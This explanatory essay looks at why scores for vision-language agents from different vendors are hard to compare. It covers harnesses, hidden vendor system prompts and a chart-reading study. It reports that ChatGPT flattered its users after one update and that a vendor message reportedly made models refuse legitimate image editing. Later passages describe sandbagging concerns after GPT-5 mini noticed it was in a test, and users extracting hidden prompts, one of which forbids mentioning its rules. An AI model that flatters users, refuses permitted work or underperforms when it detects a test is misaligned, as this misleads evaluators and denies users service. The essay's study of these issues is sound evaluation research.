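# Comparing vision-language agents across vendors: within-model tests, cross-model rankings and hidden system prompts

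## What is being compared when agents from different vendors are scored?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can include a tool call, a structured request for a program to search the web, run code or enlarge part of a picture. An agent is a model running in a loop. It calls a tool, receives the result as new input, and continues until it answers or something stops it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to VLMs, and researchers compare these products by giving each the same tasks and ranking the scores. Each score depends on both the model and the software around it. The evaluator writes some of that software, and the vendor runs the rest on its own machines, partly out of the evaluator's sight. A difference between two vendors' scores may therefore come from the models or from the software, although readers usually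 take the result for a cross-model ranking, an ordering of the models themselves.

### The path of one request

*Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025), a tutorial for Anthropic's Claude models, uses a line chart to show why a model might need a zoom tool. The chart plots sixty months of production for six product lines, and the question is whether Widget-A or Widget-E was higher in month 48, where the two lines are about eight pixels apart and right beside a point where they cross. Claude receives an image once, at a fixed resolution, and no wording of the prompt can recover a detail that is too small at that resolution.

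The request starts in the evaluator's own code, in a program called a harness or scaffold. The harness loads the chart, writes the prompt, attaches a description of the zoom tool and sends everything to the vendor. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the term to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under observation. An evaluation harness similarly sets a model's tasks and grades its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the agent harness, the system that lets a model act as an agent. The agent harness is the one that causes problems for rankings, because it changes what the model does.

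*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of harnesses on medical tasks, gives the definition in symbols. A harness *h* is a triple of procedures (*C*, *U*, *T*). At each step, *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model *m* will see. The model then samples a response from a distribution that depends on that selection. *U* carries out any tool call, checks the output and updates the state of the task, and *T* decides whether to stop. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*). A grader turns the full record of the agent's run into a score between 0 and 1, so no part of the score can be attributed to *m* alone.

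The harness passes the request to the hosted runtime, which is everything the vendor's service does between receiving a request and returning a reply. The runtime may add instructions in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that sets how the model should behave. Both the evaluator and the vendor can write system prompts. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the service inserts a special system prompt whenever a request includes tools. Anthropic lists the prompt's length there (286 tokens, or word fragments, for Claude Opus 5.5) but not its wording. A hidden system prompt is one that the vendor adds and the evaluator cannot read in full.

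The service may also resize the image before the model sees it. Under the limits in Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a 3840 × 2160 pixel chart at 2576 × 1449. Under OpenAI's published sizing rules, GPT-6 Astra receives the same chart at full size unless the evaluator asks for less. Resizing also affects the zoom tool, because the coordinates in Claude's tool calls refer to the smaller image. A harness that applied them directly to the original would crop the wrong region. To avoid this, Yasser and Abrams shrink the chart to exactly the size the service would have produced before they send it, and convert the coordinates back before they crop.

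Vendors also differ in the tool formats they accept. The zoom tool is simple, taking only four whole numbers for the edges of a rectangle, but other tools are harder to move between vendors. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an argument that may hold a dictionary with values of any type. OpenAI's interface rejects it, while Google's software kit for Gemini accepts a dictionary as an argument. The evaluator must then either restrict the tool for everyone or write a separate version for each vendor. Some smaller models have no built-in format for tool calls and write them as ordinary text, which the harness has to parse. A strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma that a lenient one would repair.

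Filters can end a request before the model makes any progress on the chart. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same prompt may run on OpenAI's own service but fail on Microsoft's Azure, which applies its own content policy to OpenAI's models. They add that such a failure looks the same in the scores as incompetence. Several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the refusal arrives as a normal response, with a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and suggests sending the request to another Claude model. An evaluator who follows this advice gets an answer from a model other than the one under test. For that reason, Inspect, the evaluation framework that UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) documents, records each such substitution.

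When the model produces a call such as zoom(x1, y1, x2, y2), other software has to execute it. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the evaluator's application, from server tools, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The zoom tool is a client tool, so the evaluator's code crops the region from the full-resolution chart, magnifies it and sends it back. If the evaluator had offered the vendor's code-execution tool instead, the model could have cropped the chart with a few lines of Python on the vendor's machines. Evaluators who run an agent's code themselves often use a container, an isolated and reproducible software environment usually created with Docker, so that every run starts from the same files and library versions.

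Once the model has the enlarged crop, it may zoom in again or answer, and the harness decides how many tries it gets. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, a study of chart-reading agents, allowed five rounds of tool calls per task and 120 seconds per call to the service. Under a time limit like that, a vendor with slow servers can lose points on charts its model would have read correctly. Vendors set limits too. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a code for a turn that the service paused because a loop of server tools reached its limit. The harness is supposed to send the content back so that the model can continue, and a harness that doesn't do this would grade an unfinished answer.

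The table sorts these differences by how much of each the evaluator can get at.

| What can differ | The evaluator controls | The evaluator can only observe | The evaluator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The question, the tool descriptions, any system prompt of their own | Token counts in the reply | The wording of a hidden system prompt |
| Image | The size and format of the file, and the detail setting where a vendor offers one | The vendor's published resizing rules, and the tokens it charges | The picture as the model receives it |
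| Tool format | Names, arguments, the parser in the harness | Rejected requests and the calls that come back | How the service writes the tool into the model's input |
| Code execution | The container for client tools | The output of server tools | The state and load of the vendor's machines |
| Filters | What happens after a refusal | Refusals that the service reports | The classifier's threshold, and any filtering that the reply does not mention |
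| Limits | Number of rounds, timeout, maximum length of a reply | Reasons for stopping, time taken | Queues and unannounced caps inside the service |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, similarly separates benchmark setup, which evaluators decide, from model access, which they often cannot control.

Settings such as image detail can change a model's score. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many vendors' models, tested this in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 13.8 percentage points higher at the default image setting than at the low one on the same 1,730 questions from the visual benchmark MMMU-Pro Vision. OpenRouter ran each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large across that many questions.

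### Three questions, one score

A confounder is a factor that differs between the things being compared and also affects the score, so that its effect is mistaken for theirs. Image resizing is a confounder when ranking models, but not when choosing a service to buy, because the buyer gets the resizing along with the model. So it matters which question the score is supposed to answer, and people use scores to answer at least three.

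The question "Which model is better?" is about the trained network itself. Researchers ask it when they want to know whether one training method produces better visual perception than another. Anyone who reads a leaderboard as a record of how capable models have become is asking it too. Answering it requires that everything outside the network stay the same, or at least not affect the ranking.

*Which model-harness system is better?* This question tests a particular model together with a particular harness, as a company would deploy it. Anthropic describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 such pairings, calls the fit between the two a practical unit for evaluation. A vendor may fairly enter its native harness, the agent software it builds for its own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's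 Codex. The answer is easy to get but holds only for that pairing, so someone who puts the same model into a different harness has to test again.

To find out whether a given tool helps a given model, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and run it again to see what that part contributed. For the chart, they would ask the question once with the zoom tool and once without it. This is a within-model comparison because the model and the vendor stay the same. Most of what the vendor adds also stays the same, although on Anthropic's service, giving the model its first tool also adds the extra system prompt. The result doesn't show whose model reads charts best.

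Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize a similar confusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that readers interpret the same published score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress and a property of the agent, and that only the last interpretation is well defined. This claim is slightly stronger than their proposals require, since they accept ranking models under one fixed harness as long as nobody applies the ranking to other harnesses.

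Their reason for that restriction is interaction, the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the zoom tool helps one model a lot and another hardly at all. The first model might then rank higher when the harness offers the tool and lower when it does not. Both rankings would be correct, so one could say which model is better only for a specified harness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a ranking describes the models themselves only if interaction is small compared with the differences between models. *MedicalHarness* measures how large the interaction is by splitting the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs.

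### Why a closed model comes with its runtime

All of this assumes that the evaluator can change one thing at a time. That is often possible with harnesses, though laborious, but mostly impossible with hosted runtimes because the leading commercial models are closed. The vendor keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced) private and gives customers access to the model only through a service that it runs or licenses.

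To test whether Claude Opus 5.5 reads charts better than GPT-6 Astra, an evaluator would ideally run each model in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's runtimes. An outsider can only run Claude in Anthropic's runtime and GPT in OpenAI's, so the model and runtime always change together. A larger benchmark would measure the difference in scores more precisely, but it would not show how much of that difference comes from the model. Using the same harness for every model does not solve this problem either, because it standardizes the evaluator's code but not the vendors' runtimes.

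By contrast, an evaluator can download two open-weight models, run both on the same machine with the same serving software, and read every word that goes into each. Epoch AI even measured the host's effect by sending the same questions to the same open models through a series of commercial providers and changing only the provider. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to compare the hosts that its vendor has approved. Anthropic lists several for Claude, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock accepts images of up to 5 megabytes, while Anthropic's own service accepts up to 10. Running Claude on two of these hosts would show whether such differences matter for Claude, but not how Claude reads a chart after OpenAI's image processing.

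Even if vendors agreed to run each other's models and fill in the missing combinations, the results would be hard to interpret. For some tools, including one that runs shell commands, Anthropic publishes the format and trains Claude on it, so part of what makes the runtime work well is already in the model. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that running a rival's model in a native harness shows how well it works with a stack designed for something else. A closed model might do badly in a competitor's runtime only because the two are poorly matched.

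## Why did one study of chart-reading agents decline to rank its models?

In April 2026, Lu and colleagues published scores for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, all tested on the same charts. Surprisingly, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy without tools was 17 percentage points higher than Haiku's. Readers can rank the models from these scores, but Lu and colleagues never put the two families in one table. They thought the vendors' services might be adding their own instructions, so they based claims about cause and effect on how each model's score changed when it received tools.

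### Copying a chart, then answering from the copy

Lu and colleagues mainly studied whether agents do better with tools that let them read a chart's specification and manipulate the chart, as a person might by zooming in or hiding a line. A plotting library such as Plotly draws the chart from this specification, a structured text file that holds the exact data, the axis ranges and the colour of every line. An agent that sees only the picture has to estimate values that the specification contains.

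The study's benchmark, iPlotBench, has 500 interactive Plotly charts, with 100 each of line, dot-line, vertical bar, horizontal bar and pie charts. The researchers generated them by adapting the method used to make FigureQA, a 2018 dataset of questions about synthetic charts. Some of the 6,706 yes-or-no questions ask whether an item is the minimum, maximum or median, some ask whether one item is less than another, and some ask about shape, such as whether two lines cross. Half of the answers for each chart are yes, so an agent that always answers yes scores 50%.

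In each session, the agent first receives a picture of a chart and writes a Plotly specification that recreates it, then answers about 13 questions on that chart. The tools read only the specification the agent wrote, not the original, so if the agent misread a bar of 45 as 40 while copying, the tool will report 40.

A program grades both tasks, because a VLM acting as judge could misread charts in the same way as the models under test. To score the copy's data, the program pairs each line or set of bars in the original with its closest match in the copy. It then measures the distance *D* between them, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst match. Each pair scores e^(−5*D*). The program adds up these scores and divides by the number of lines or sets of bars in whichever chart has more, so missing and extra ones both lower the result.

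Lu and colleagues ran Haiku in four conditions:

- *Vision*: no tools.
- *+Inter*: tools for interacting with the copy. The agent can zoom, hide or show a line, and select a region to learn which points it contains.
- *+Intro*: a tool for "introspection", which returns the full specification of the copy.
- *Full*: both sets of tools.

All of these tools work on a chart the agent has already drawn, so every condition except Vision must also include a drawing tool. The effect of the tools may therefore include the benefit of seeing the agent's drawn copy of the chart on screen. Agents decide whether to use any tool, and the five-round limit applies to each question separately.

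Haiku answered 77.8% of the questions correctly in Vision, 78.5% in +Inter, 80.2% in +Intro and 80.6% in Full. Reading the specification accounts for most of the gain. Interaction mattered more for questions about shape. On charts that Haiku had copied well (a data score of at least 0.9), its accuracy on these questions rose from 73.8% in Vision to 80.4% in +Inter and 80.5% in Full. The study's abstract highlights this 6.7-point gain from Vision to Full, but the figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because Haiku made new copies in each condition and the well-copied charts may differ between conditions.

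More tools did not always help. Haiku's copies were most accurate in +Intro, with a data score of 0.902, against 0.885 in Vision and 0.891 in Full. Lu and colleagues think that needless zooming used up the allowance of tool calls. Haiku did make far fewer interaction calls when it could read the specification, with 267 in Full against 928 in +Inter.

### Two vendors, two setups

Haiku ran in Docker containers. Each held a program that turns charts into images, Python, Plotly, and a server that offered the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The Qwen models ran without a container. A Python script kept track of their sessions and sent requests in OpenAI's format to either OpenRouter or vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own machines. Lu and colleagues do not say which Qwen models ran through which. Both families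 received the same prompts and tool descriptions.

An appendix on the execution environment lists these differences and adds that vendor runtimes "may include undisclosed system prompts". It includes this among the ways the Qwen setup differed from Claude's, but the concern applies at least as much to Claude. A container isolates the tools and files, but Claude still runs in a hosted runtime with a hidden system prompt. A Qwen model running locally under vLLM has no vendor between it and the evaluator. Lu and colleagues put the point better in the main text, where they apply it to providers in general.

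The agent software may also have differed. Lu and colleagues don't name the program that ran Claude's loop in the benchmark, but they released a package for building chart agents. *Deep Data*, the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes it as "built on Claude SDK" and lists Claude Code as the way it reaches the model. The package covers the study's demonstrations, such as an agent that explores a dataset by itself, and not the benchmark. In one demonstration, the agent calls tools named Read, Glob and Bash, which are Claude Code's names for them. The benchmark may have used Claude Code too. Its copying prompt starts by telling the model to read a file called input.png, which suits an agent that can open files, as Haiku's container would have allowed, better than a model that receives its picture inside the request, as the Qwen models did.

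If Haiku ran in Claude Code, its vendor's own harness, it worked under instructions written for a coding assistant, while the Qwen models ran in a plain script. The two families would then have received the same user message but different system prompts. This is an inference, and the benchmark may have used something simpler than Claude Code.

### What could produce a 17-point gap?

The table shows Lu and colleagues' scores for both families. Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. Qwen3-VL-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token.

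| Model | Active parameters | Data score of copies, Vision → Full | Correct answers, Vision | Correct answers, Full | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not given | 0.885 → 0.891 | 77.8% | 80.6% | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3 billion | 0.852 → 0.642 | 94.8% | 87.0% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 billion | 0.878 → 0.904 | 95.1% | 96.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 billion | 0.881 → 0.883 | 95.6% | 93.3% | −2.3 |
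| Qwen-VL-Max | Over 72 billion (estimate) | 0.916 → 0.922 | 97.1% | 97.3% | +0.2 |

Ranking the models by their answers in Vision would put Haiku last, 17 points behind a Qwen model with only 3 billion active parameters. Comparing each model with itself would show that the tools helped Haiku and hurt the small Qwen. Both readings are arithmetically correct, but they would lead to different decisions. A developer who picked the small Qwen from the ranking and then gave it the tools would lower its score by almost eight points, though it would still be ahead of Haiku.

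The ranking also depends on which tools the models have. With all the tools, the small Qwen's lead over Haiku shrinks to 6.4 points. Within the Qwen family, the 32B model is half a point ahead of the 235B model without tools and 2.7 points behind it with them.

Without tools, Haiku copied the charts more accurately than the small Qwen did, with a data score of 0.885 against 0.852, but answered far more questions wrongly. The gap persists on charts that each model had copied well, where Haiku got 83.2% right and the small Qwen 95.9%. Even on these charts, Haiku missed about one in six of the questions that ask only whether one item is less than another, although it had just written out the relevant numbers fairly accurately. Haiku may simply be worse at these questions, since a model can copy data well and reason about it badly. But one would also expect this pattern if something in Haiku's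 setup interfered between copying and answering.

Several things besides chart-reading ability could have affected the scores. A hidden system prompt, or the agent software's own, might have told Haiku to behave in ways that don't suit rapid yes-or-no questions. The services may have processed the pictures differently. Different programs kept the two families' session histories, and if one of them shortened or dropped earlier material, its model would have answered later questions with less information. The grading program had to parse each reply as 0 or 1, and slow calls could time out. The appendix does not report how often either problem occurred or how it affected the scores. It also omits the reasoning budget and sampling settings, and a model that reasons at length before answering has an advantage over one that replies at once.

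Two other possible explanations for the 17-point gap don't involve the runtime. The first is averaging. Haiku's 77.8% counts every question equally, but when Lu and colleagues averaged within each chart first, Haiku scored 79.4%. They do not specify which method they used for the Qwen models, so up to 1.6 points of the gap could come from this difference. The second is training data. Because iPlotBench is built the way FigureQA was, a model trained on FigureQA or something like it would have an advantage on these charts in particular. That advantage would be real, but it would not be the general chart-reading skill that a ranking appears to measure. There is no evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on such data, but the study gives no way to rule it out.

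The missing container is a weaker candidate, at least for this gap, because a model without tools has little use for one.

The study cannot show which of these factors mattered, because they all changed together when Lu and colleagues switched from Claude to Qwen. The researchers could have separated some of them by running the Qwen models' Python script inside a container and by using it to run Haiku too, since OpenRouter also carries Claude models. If Haiku had scored 90% under that script, the setup would have explained most of the gap. If it had stayed at 78%, ability would have become a much better explanation, although hidden prompts and image processing could still have contributed.

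### Do larger models gain more from the tools?

Lu and colleagues do compare models in one respect, concluding that their tools help more capable models more and that models with roughly 20 billion or more active parameters benefit consistently. They base this on the four Qwen models alone. Leaving Haiku out is consistent with their caution about comparing vendors, but it also helps their claim, since Haiku had the lowest score without tools and the largest gain with them.

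Even among the Qwen models, the claim fits the scores poorly. Qwen3-VL-32B has 32 billion active parameters, well above the supposed threshold, but the tools lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points and improved its copies by only 0.002. On the charts it copied well, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points on questions about shape, which interaction should help with most. From the fewest active parameters to the most, the models' accuracy changed by −7.8, +0.9, −2.3 and +0.2 points. The smallest model clearly did badly with the tools, but there is no steady rise after that. Qwen-VL-Max started at 97.1%, so it could not have gained much.

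The claim also needs an assumption that the separate results do not. Saying that the tools hurt the small Qwen in this setup requires assuming that nothing else changed when Lu and colleagues added them. Attributing the harm to the model's small size also requires assuming that the way each model was served did not affect how much the tools helped. This is more plausible for the Qwen models than it would be across vendors, because they shared a script. But some may have run on vLLM and others through OpenRouter, and the services behind OpenRouter may have handled tool calls differently. A faulty tool-call parser on one route could produce the same results as a model too small to manage its tools.

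The published numbers contain a clue about how the small Qwen failed. Lu and colleagues recalculated the data scores with milder and harsher penalties, replacing the 5 in e^(−5*D*) with 1, 3, 7 and 10. With tools, the small Qwen's score dropped from 0.783 under the mildest penalty to 0.667 under the next, and then declined only slowly, to 0.616 under the harshest. Suppose that two thirds of its copied data had a tiny error, *D* = 0.008, and the other third had the maximum error, *D* = 1. With a penalty of λ in place of the 5, the score would be

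(2/3) · e^(−0.008λ) + (1/3) · e^(−λ),

and this matches all five published values to within about 0.001. Other mixtures might fit as well. But the pattern suggests copies that were either nearly perfect or useless, whereas the same model's scores without tools fell gradually, as they would with errors of many sizes.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is roughly that the model loses track of its task while using tools, which could produce this all-or-nothing failure. A parser that breaks on certain calls could also cause it, as could a limit that ends the run before the model has written out its final copy. Checking the logs of the failed runs would probably identify the cause. Copying cannot be the whole problem, because the small Qwen also lost 5.9 points of accuracy on charts it had copied well. Most of that loss came from questions about whether one item is less than another, which should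 be easy to answer with exact values.

Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for any benchmark score. Qwen-VL-Max's gain of 0.2 points amounts to about 13 of 6,706 questions, a difference that a second run might erase. The 17-point gap amounts to over 1,100 questions, too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

### Similar caution in later work

Two papers from October 2026 are similarly careful about what their scores describe. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had AI agents search the code of a working software product for security flaws. Each of the 24 rows in their main table pairs a model with the software that ran it, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex or Composer-2.5 in the code editor Cursor. To test whether a better prompt and a map of the code help, they compare each model with its own baseline. The small open-weight model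 Gemma-4-31B went from 13 confirmed flaws to 25.5, averaged over two runs, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. A single run typically recovered only 68–91% of the flaws that a model found across both runs, and they argue against leaderboards based on one run.

Galea Curmi and Wilde then compare the gains across four models and conclude that help such as a map of the code adds less as models become more capable. Lu and colleagues concluded the opposite about their chart tools. Both could be right, since a map gives the model information while chart tools give it more to manage. But Galea Curmi and Wilde's newer conclusion depends on the same extra assumption, because their four models ran in three different harnesses.

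In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put four inexpensive models from different vendors through ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, ten times each. All four used the same harness, Browser-Use, an open-source program that turned each model's output into clicks and keypresses. The researchers switched off the experiments' response deadlines so that a model would not lose points because its service was slow. Even so, they write that their results describe each model together with Browser-Use "rather than the model alone".

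One of the study's experiments shows why it was right not to rank the models. People respond faster when a cloud of moving dots drifts more clearly in one direction, and the experiment tests whether agents do too. None of the 21 sessions with enough data showed the effect, but Browser-Use gives the model single screenshots, which contain no motion.

The study does publish a ranking, and Gemini 3 Flash comes first however the sessions are averaged. Lower down, the order depends on how unfinished experiments are treated. When every session is counted, Qwen3-VL-235B comes last with 26.4 points out of 100, behind GPT-5.4-nano with 36.1. When only sessions that produced enough data to test are counted, Qwen scores 48.3 and GPT-5.4-nano 45.7. Qwen left most of its experiments unfinished, but the study used only one harness, Browser-Use, so we can't tell whether the cause was the model or its fit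 with that harness.

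## What do vendors add to a request that the evaluator cannot see?

Lu and colleagues could only suspect that vendors add instructions to requests, but OpenAI had admitted doing so in 2024. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user sent GPT-4o mini a four-token system prompt. The model replied, "Yes, that's correct! I have information and knowledge up to October 2023." The user hadn't mentioned that date, and the model was replying to a sentence about its training data that OpenAI had added.

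An OpenAI employee confirmed this in the thread. The employee explained that GPT-4o mini made more mistakes about recent events without the sentence, and that OpenAI wanted the model to work well even for developers who don't read the documentation. The employee said such additions were rare, admitted that OpenAI should have documented this one, and promised to suggest a public page listing them all.

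### Four kinds of vendor-written instruction

The amount of vendor text a model receives depends on how people access it. Evaluators mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own code send requests to the vendor. Vendors also write instructions for their apps, their native harnesses and the open-weight models they release.

| Kind of instruction | When the model receives it | What outsiders can read in late 2026 |
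|---|---|---|
| Consumer-app prompt | Someone types into an app such as ChatGPT or Claude | Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's |
| Native-harness prompt | The model runs in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI | The prompts for Codex and Gemini CLI are in open-source code. Claude Code's can be recovered from its software package |
| Prompt added to a plain API call | The evaluator's own code calls the service | Anthropic documents part of one prompt. OpenAI documents that some models know the date, but not the text they receive |
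| Default prompt in a chat template | Someone runs an open-weight model | The full text comes with the weights |

Consumer-app prompts matter least for benchmarks, but they affect anyone who compares models by typing into two apps. OpenAI had to fix one in April 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. An OpenAI employee wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The software developer Simon Willison had to rely on copies that someone else had used a trick to extract from the model to find out what OpenAI had changed (*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, 2025).

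Native-harness prompts are much longer, and outsiders can study them. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) took Claude Code's prompt from its published package and counted 1,490 lines and about 78,000 characters. Codex's prompt had 298 lines and about 22,000 characters. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, assembles its prompt from pieces as it runs, so Mason wrote a program to join them with every optional section switched on. The result was 245 lines, though a real session may use fewer. These prompts date from February 2026, and vendors can change them with any release. The counts also exclude anything the vendor's service adds.

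The default prompts of open-weight models are the easiest to inspect because they are in the chat template, a small program distributed with the weights that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL inserts "You are a helpful assistant" if the evaluator supplies no system prompt. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds a knowledge cutoff and a date whether or not the evaluator supplies a system prompt. An evaluator who runs the model can delete these lines, but one who rents it from a hosting company has to trust that the company uses the published template.

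That leaves plain API calls, which most evaluators use and which vendors document least.

### The date in GPT-5's replies

Willison described the best-known example in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025). On 15 August 2025, he sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API, and it replied with the correct date, "2025-08-15". A language model has no clock and Willison had given it no tools, so the date must have been in the text it received. When he asked again with his own system prompt, "speak french", GPT-5 gave the same date in French, which showed that his prompt had been added to OpenAI's hidden one and had not replaced it.

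Willison also reproduced a longer text that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted from the model. It contained the date and a description of GPT-5 as an assistant accessed through an API. It also set a default "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale where 1 means the bare minimum and 10 means as much detail as possible. The model was supposed to override this default if the developer asked for longer or shorter answers.

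A version in *TO OPENAI*, a forum post from the same month, instructed GPT-5 to avoid Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bold text), tables, and LaTeX (a notation for mathematics) unless a developer explicitly asked for them. Bullet lists were acceptable. The reason given was that the developer's app might not be able to display anything else.

Defaults like these probably make little difference on a benchmark that requires yes-or-no answers, as the chart study did. They could matter more when a judge scores free-form image descriptions and prefers detail, because GPT-5 would have an instruction to be brief that its competitors might not have. An evaluator could reduce this difference by specifying the same length and format for every model, since OpenAI's instruction allows explicit requests to override it.

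*TO OPENAI* also complains that OpenAI adds a separate "vision safety" message that makes models refuse legitimate tasks such as image editing. The post gives neither the wording nor a count of refusals, so this is weaker evidence than the date. If the complaint is right, a VLM could lose points on some pictures because of an instruction that no text-only test would reveal.

### How far can extracted text be trusted?

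Users extract a hidden prompt by coaxing the model into repeating it, but the model can invent instructions that sound just as fluent. Willison could not confirm Hughes's text himself, but he thought it was probably accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" settings, without mentioning a number, it answered that they were about 3 out of 10.

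The two versions of the GPT-5 text also fit together. Hughes's breaks off in the middle of a sentence about apps that display the output, and the forum's version continues that sentence into the formatting rule. If the two users worked independently, the model is unlikely to have invented the same sentence twice. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5, now part of *Using GPT-6*, gives further support. According to that guide, GPT-5 doesn't use Markdown by default in the API because some developers' apps can't display it, which is the same reason as in the extracted text. The guide doesn't mention a hidden prompt, though, and training could produce the same behavior.

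Other cases are more doubtful. In 2026, dmarkin reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and attributed the date to its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation gives 31 August 2025. Someone replying for the forum reproduced the answer and thought a "platform-provided system prompt" might be influencing it. OpenAI may have put the wrong date in the prompt, or the model may have made up both the date and its source. When GPT-5.5 also gave June 2024, the user who started *Stealth Model Swap?* concluded that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model, while another user called the answer a hallucination. The model's answer alone doesn't show which user was right.

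An evaluator also learns little when a model refuses to discuss a hidden prompt or denies having one, because the prompt may forbid the model from mentioning it. In January 2025 a developer extracted a hidden prompt from OpenAI's voice service and posted it in *Realtime API*. One of its rules was not to mention the rules, even when asked.

Extracted text is most convincing when it includes a fact the model could not have learned in training, such as today's date, or when several people recover the same words in separate sessions. Even then, it applies only to one model at one time. By February 2026, the text a user extracted from GPT-5.2 no longer discouraged Markdown. It banned emojis and stock phrases such as "Great question", and stated that the model could accept images.

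### The wrong date in a simulation

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, such as a vending machine for a year. In September 2025, the company's Lukas Petersson complained in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that the injected date showed models they were being tested. The simulation was set in August 2026. GPT-5 mini noticed that this conflicted with its "system date" of 17 September 2025 and considered asking whether to start the simulation from the later date. In other runs, it went on to question the rest of its environment, remarking that suppliers accepted payment and delivered suspiciously easily.

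Petersson worried that models behave differently when they detect that they are in a simulation, and may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The runs he posted show that a model detected the test, but not whether its score changed. Measuring that would require running the simulation with and without the injected date, and OpenAI offered no way to remove the date.

One reader suggested setting the simulation to today's date. Andon Labs replied that it then couldn't repeat the same test on later models. Another reader pointed out that even with the date removed, a model can take a missing or inconsistent internet as a sign that it is being tested, because agents in real use often have internet access.

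An OpenAI employee asked in the comments whether a setting to override the date would help, and promised to take "a serious look" at offering one. The employee's main concern was that having many small options would make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, the answer was "unfortunately not soon". The API team mostly liked the idea but had other priorities.

Later models handle the conflict differently. In February 2026, the developer who started the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* told four models to act as if the date were 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the real date, and wrote that the system message outranked the developer's instruction. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February. The developer asked each model only once, but the result suggests that an injected date can mislead one model but not its successor.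 The text extracted from GPT-5.2 in the same thread contains no date, although the extraction may be incomplete.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it, in UTC (the international reference time). The guide to GPT-6 doesn't mention a date, so it is unclear whether the newer models receive one.

What OpenAI adds to a GPT-5.6 Luna request depends on which tools are attached. A developer in Bogotá tested the model late on Thursday 13 August 2026, when it was already Friday in UTC, and posted the results as *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. Without tools, Luna gave Thursday's date, as stated in the developer's prompt. With OpenAI's web search tool attached, it gave Friday's date without running a search. It still did so when the developer used stronger wording, repeated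 the local date after the question or gave the tool the user's time zone. In *Assist can't get the date right*, a user of the home-automation software Home Assistant described the same symptom. With web search enabled, Luna gave Thursday's forecast when asked late on Tuesday about "tomorrow".

Despite the title of Petersson's post, Andon Labs has continued to test OpenAI's models. The conference AI Engineer (2026) published results from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulation, in which GPT-5.5 finished behind Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Readers cannot tell whether an injected date affected GPT-5.5's rank.

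### What Anthropic adds when a request includes tools

Anthropic discloses more about the system prompt that its service inserts when a request includes tools. The current template in Anthropic's *Define tools* begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". It then instructs the model to write text and numbers as they are, and lists and other structured data in JSON, a standard data format. The tool definitions come next, followed by the evaluator's own system prompt. If the evaluator's prompt begins "You are an expert chart reader", that line therefore appears in the middle of the full system prompt.

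Anthropic's published template shows two parts only as placeholders, "formatting instructions" and "tool configuration". The sentences it does print total 68 words, while the whole addition, excluding the tool definitions, takes 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The placeholders therefore probably stand for more than half of the addition.

The length also depends on the model and the settings. Forcing Haiku 5.5 to call a tool raises it to 406 tokens. Opus 4.1 receives 313 tokens, or 315 with a forced call, and one older model receives 804. Anthropic published the same template in August 2025, so these differences must come from the unpublished parts or from how each model divides text into tokens. Even a comparison between two Claude models may therefore involve different hidden instructions.

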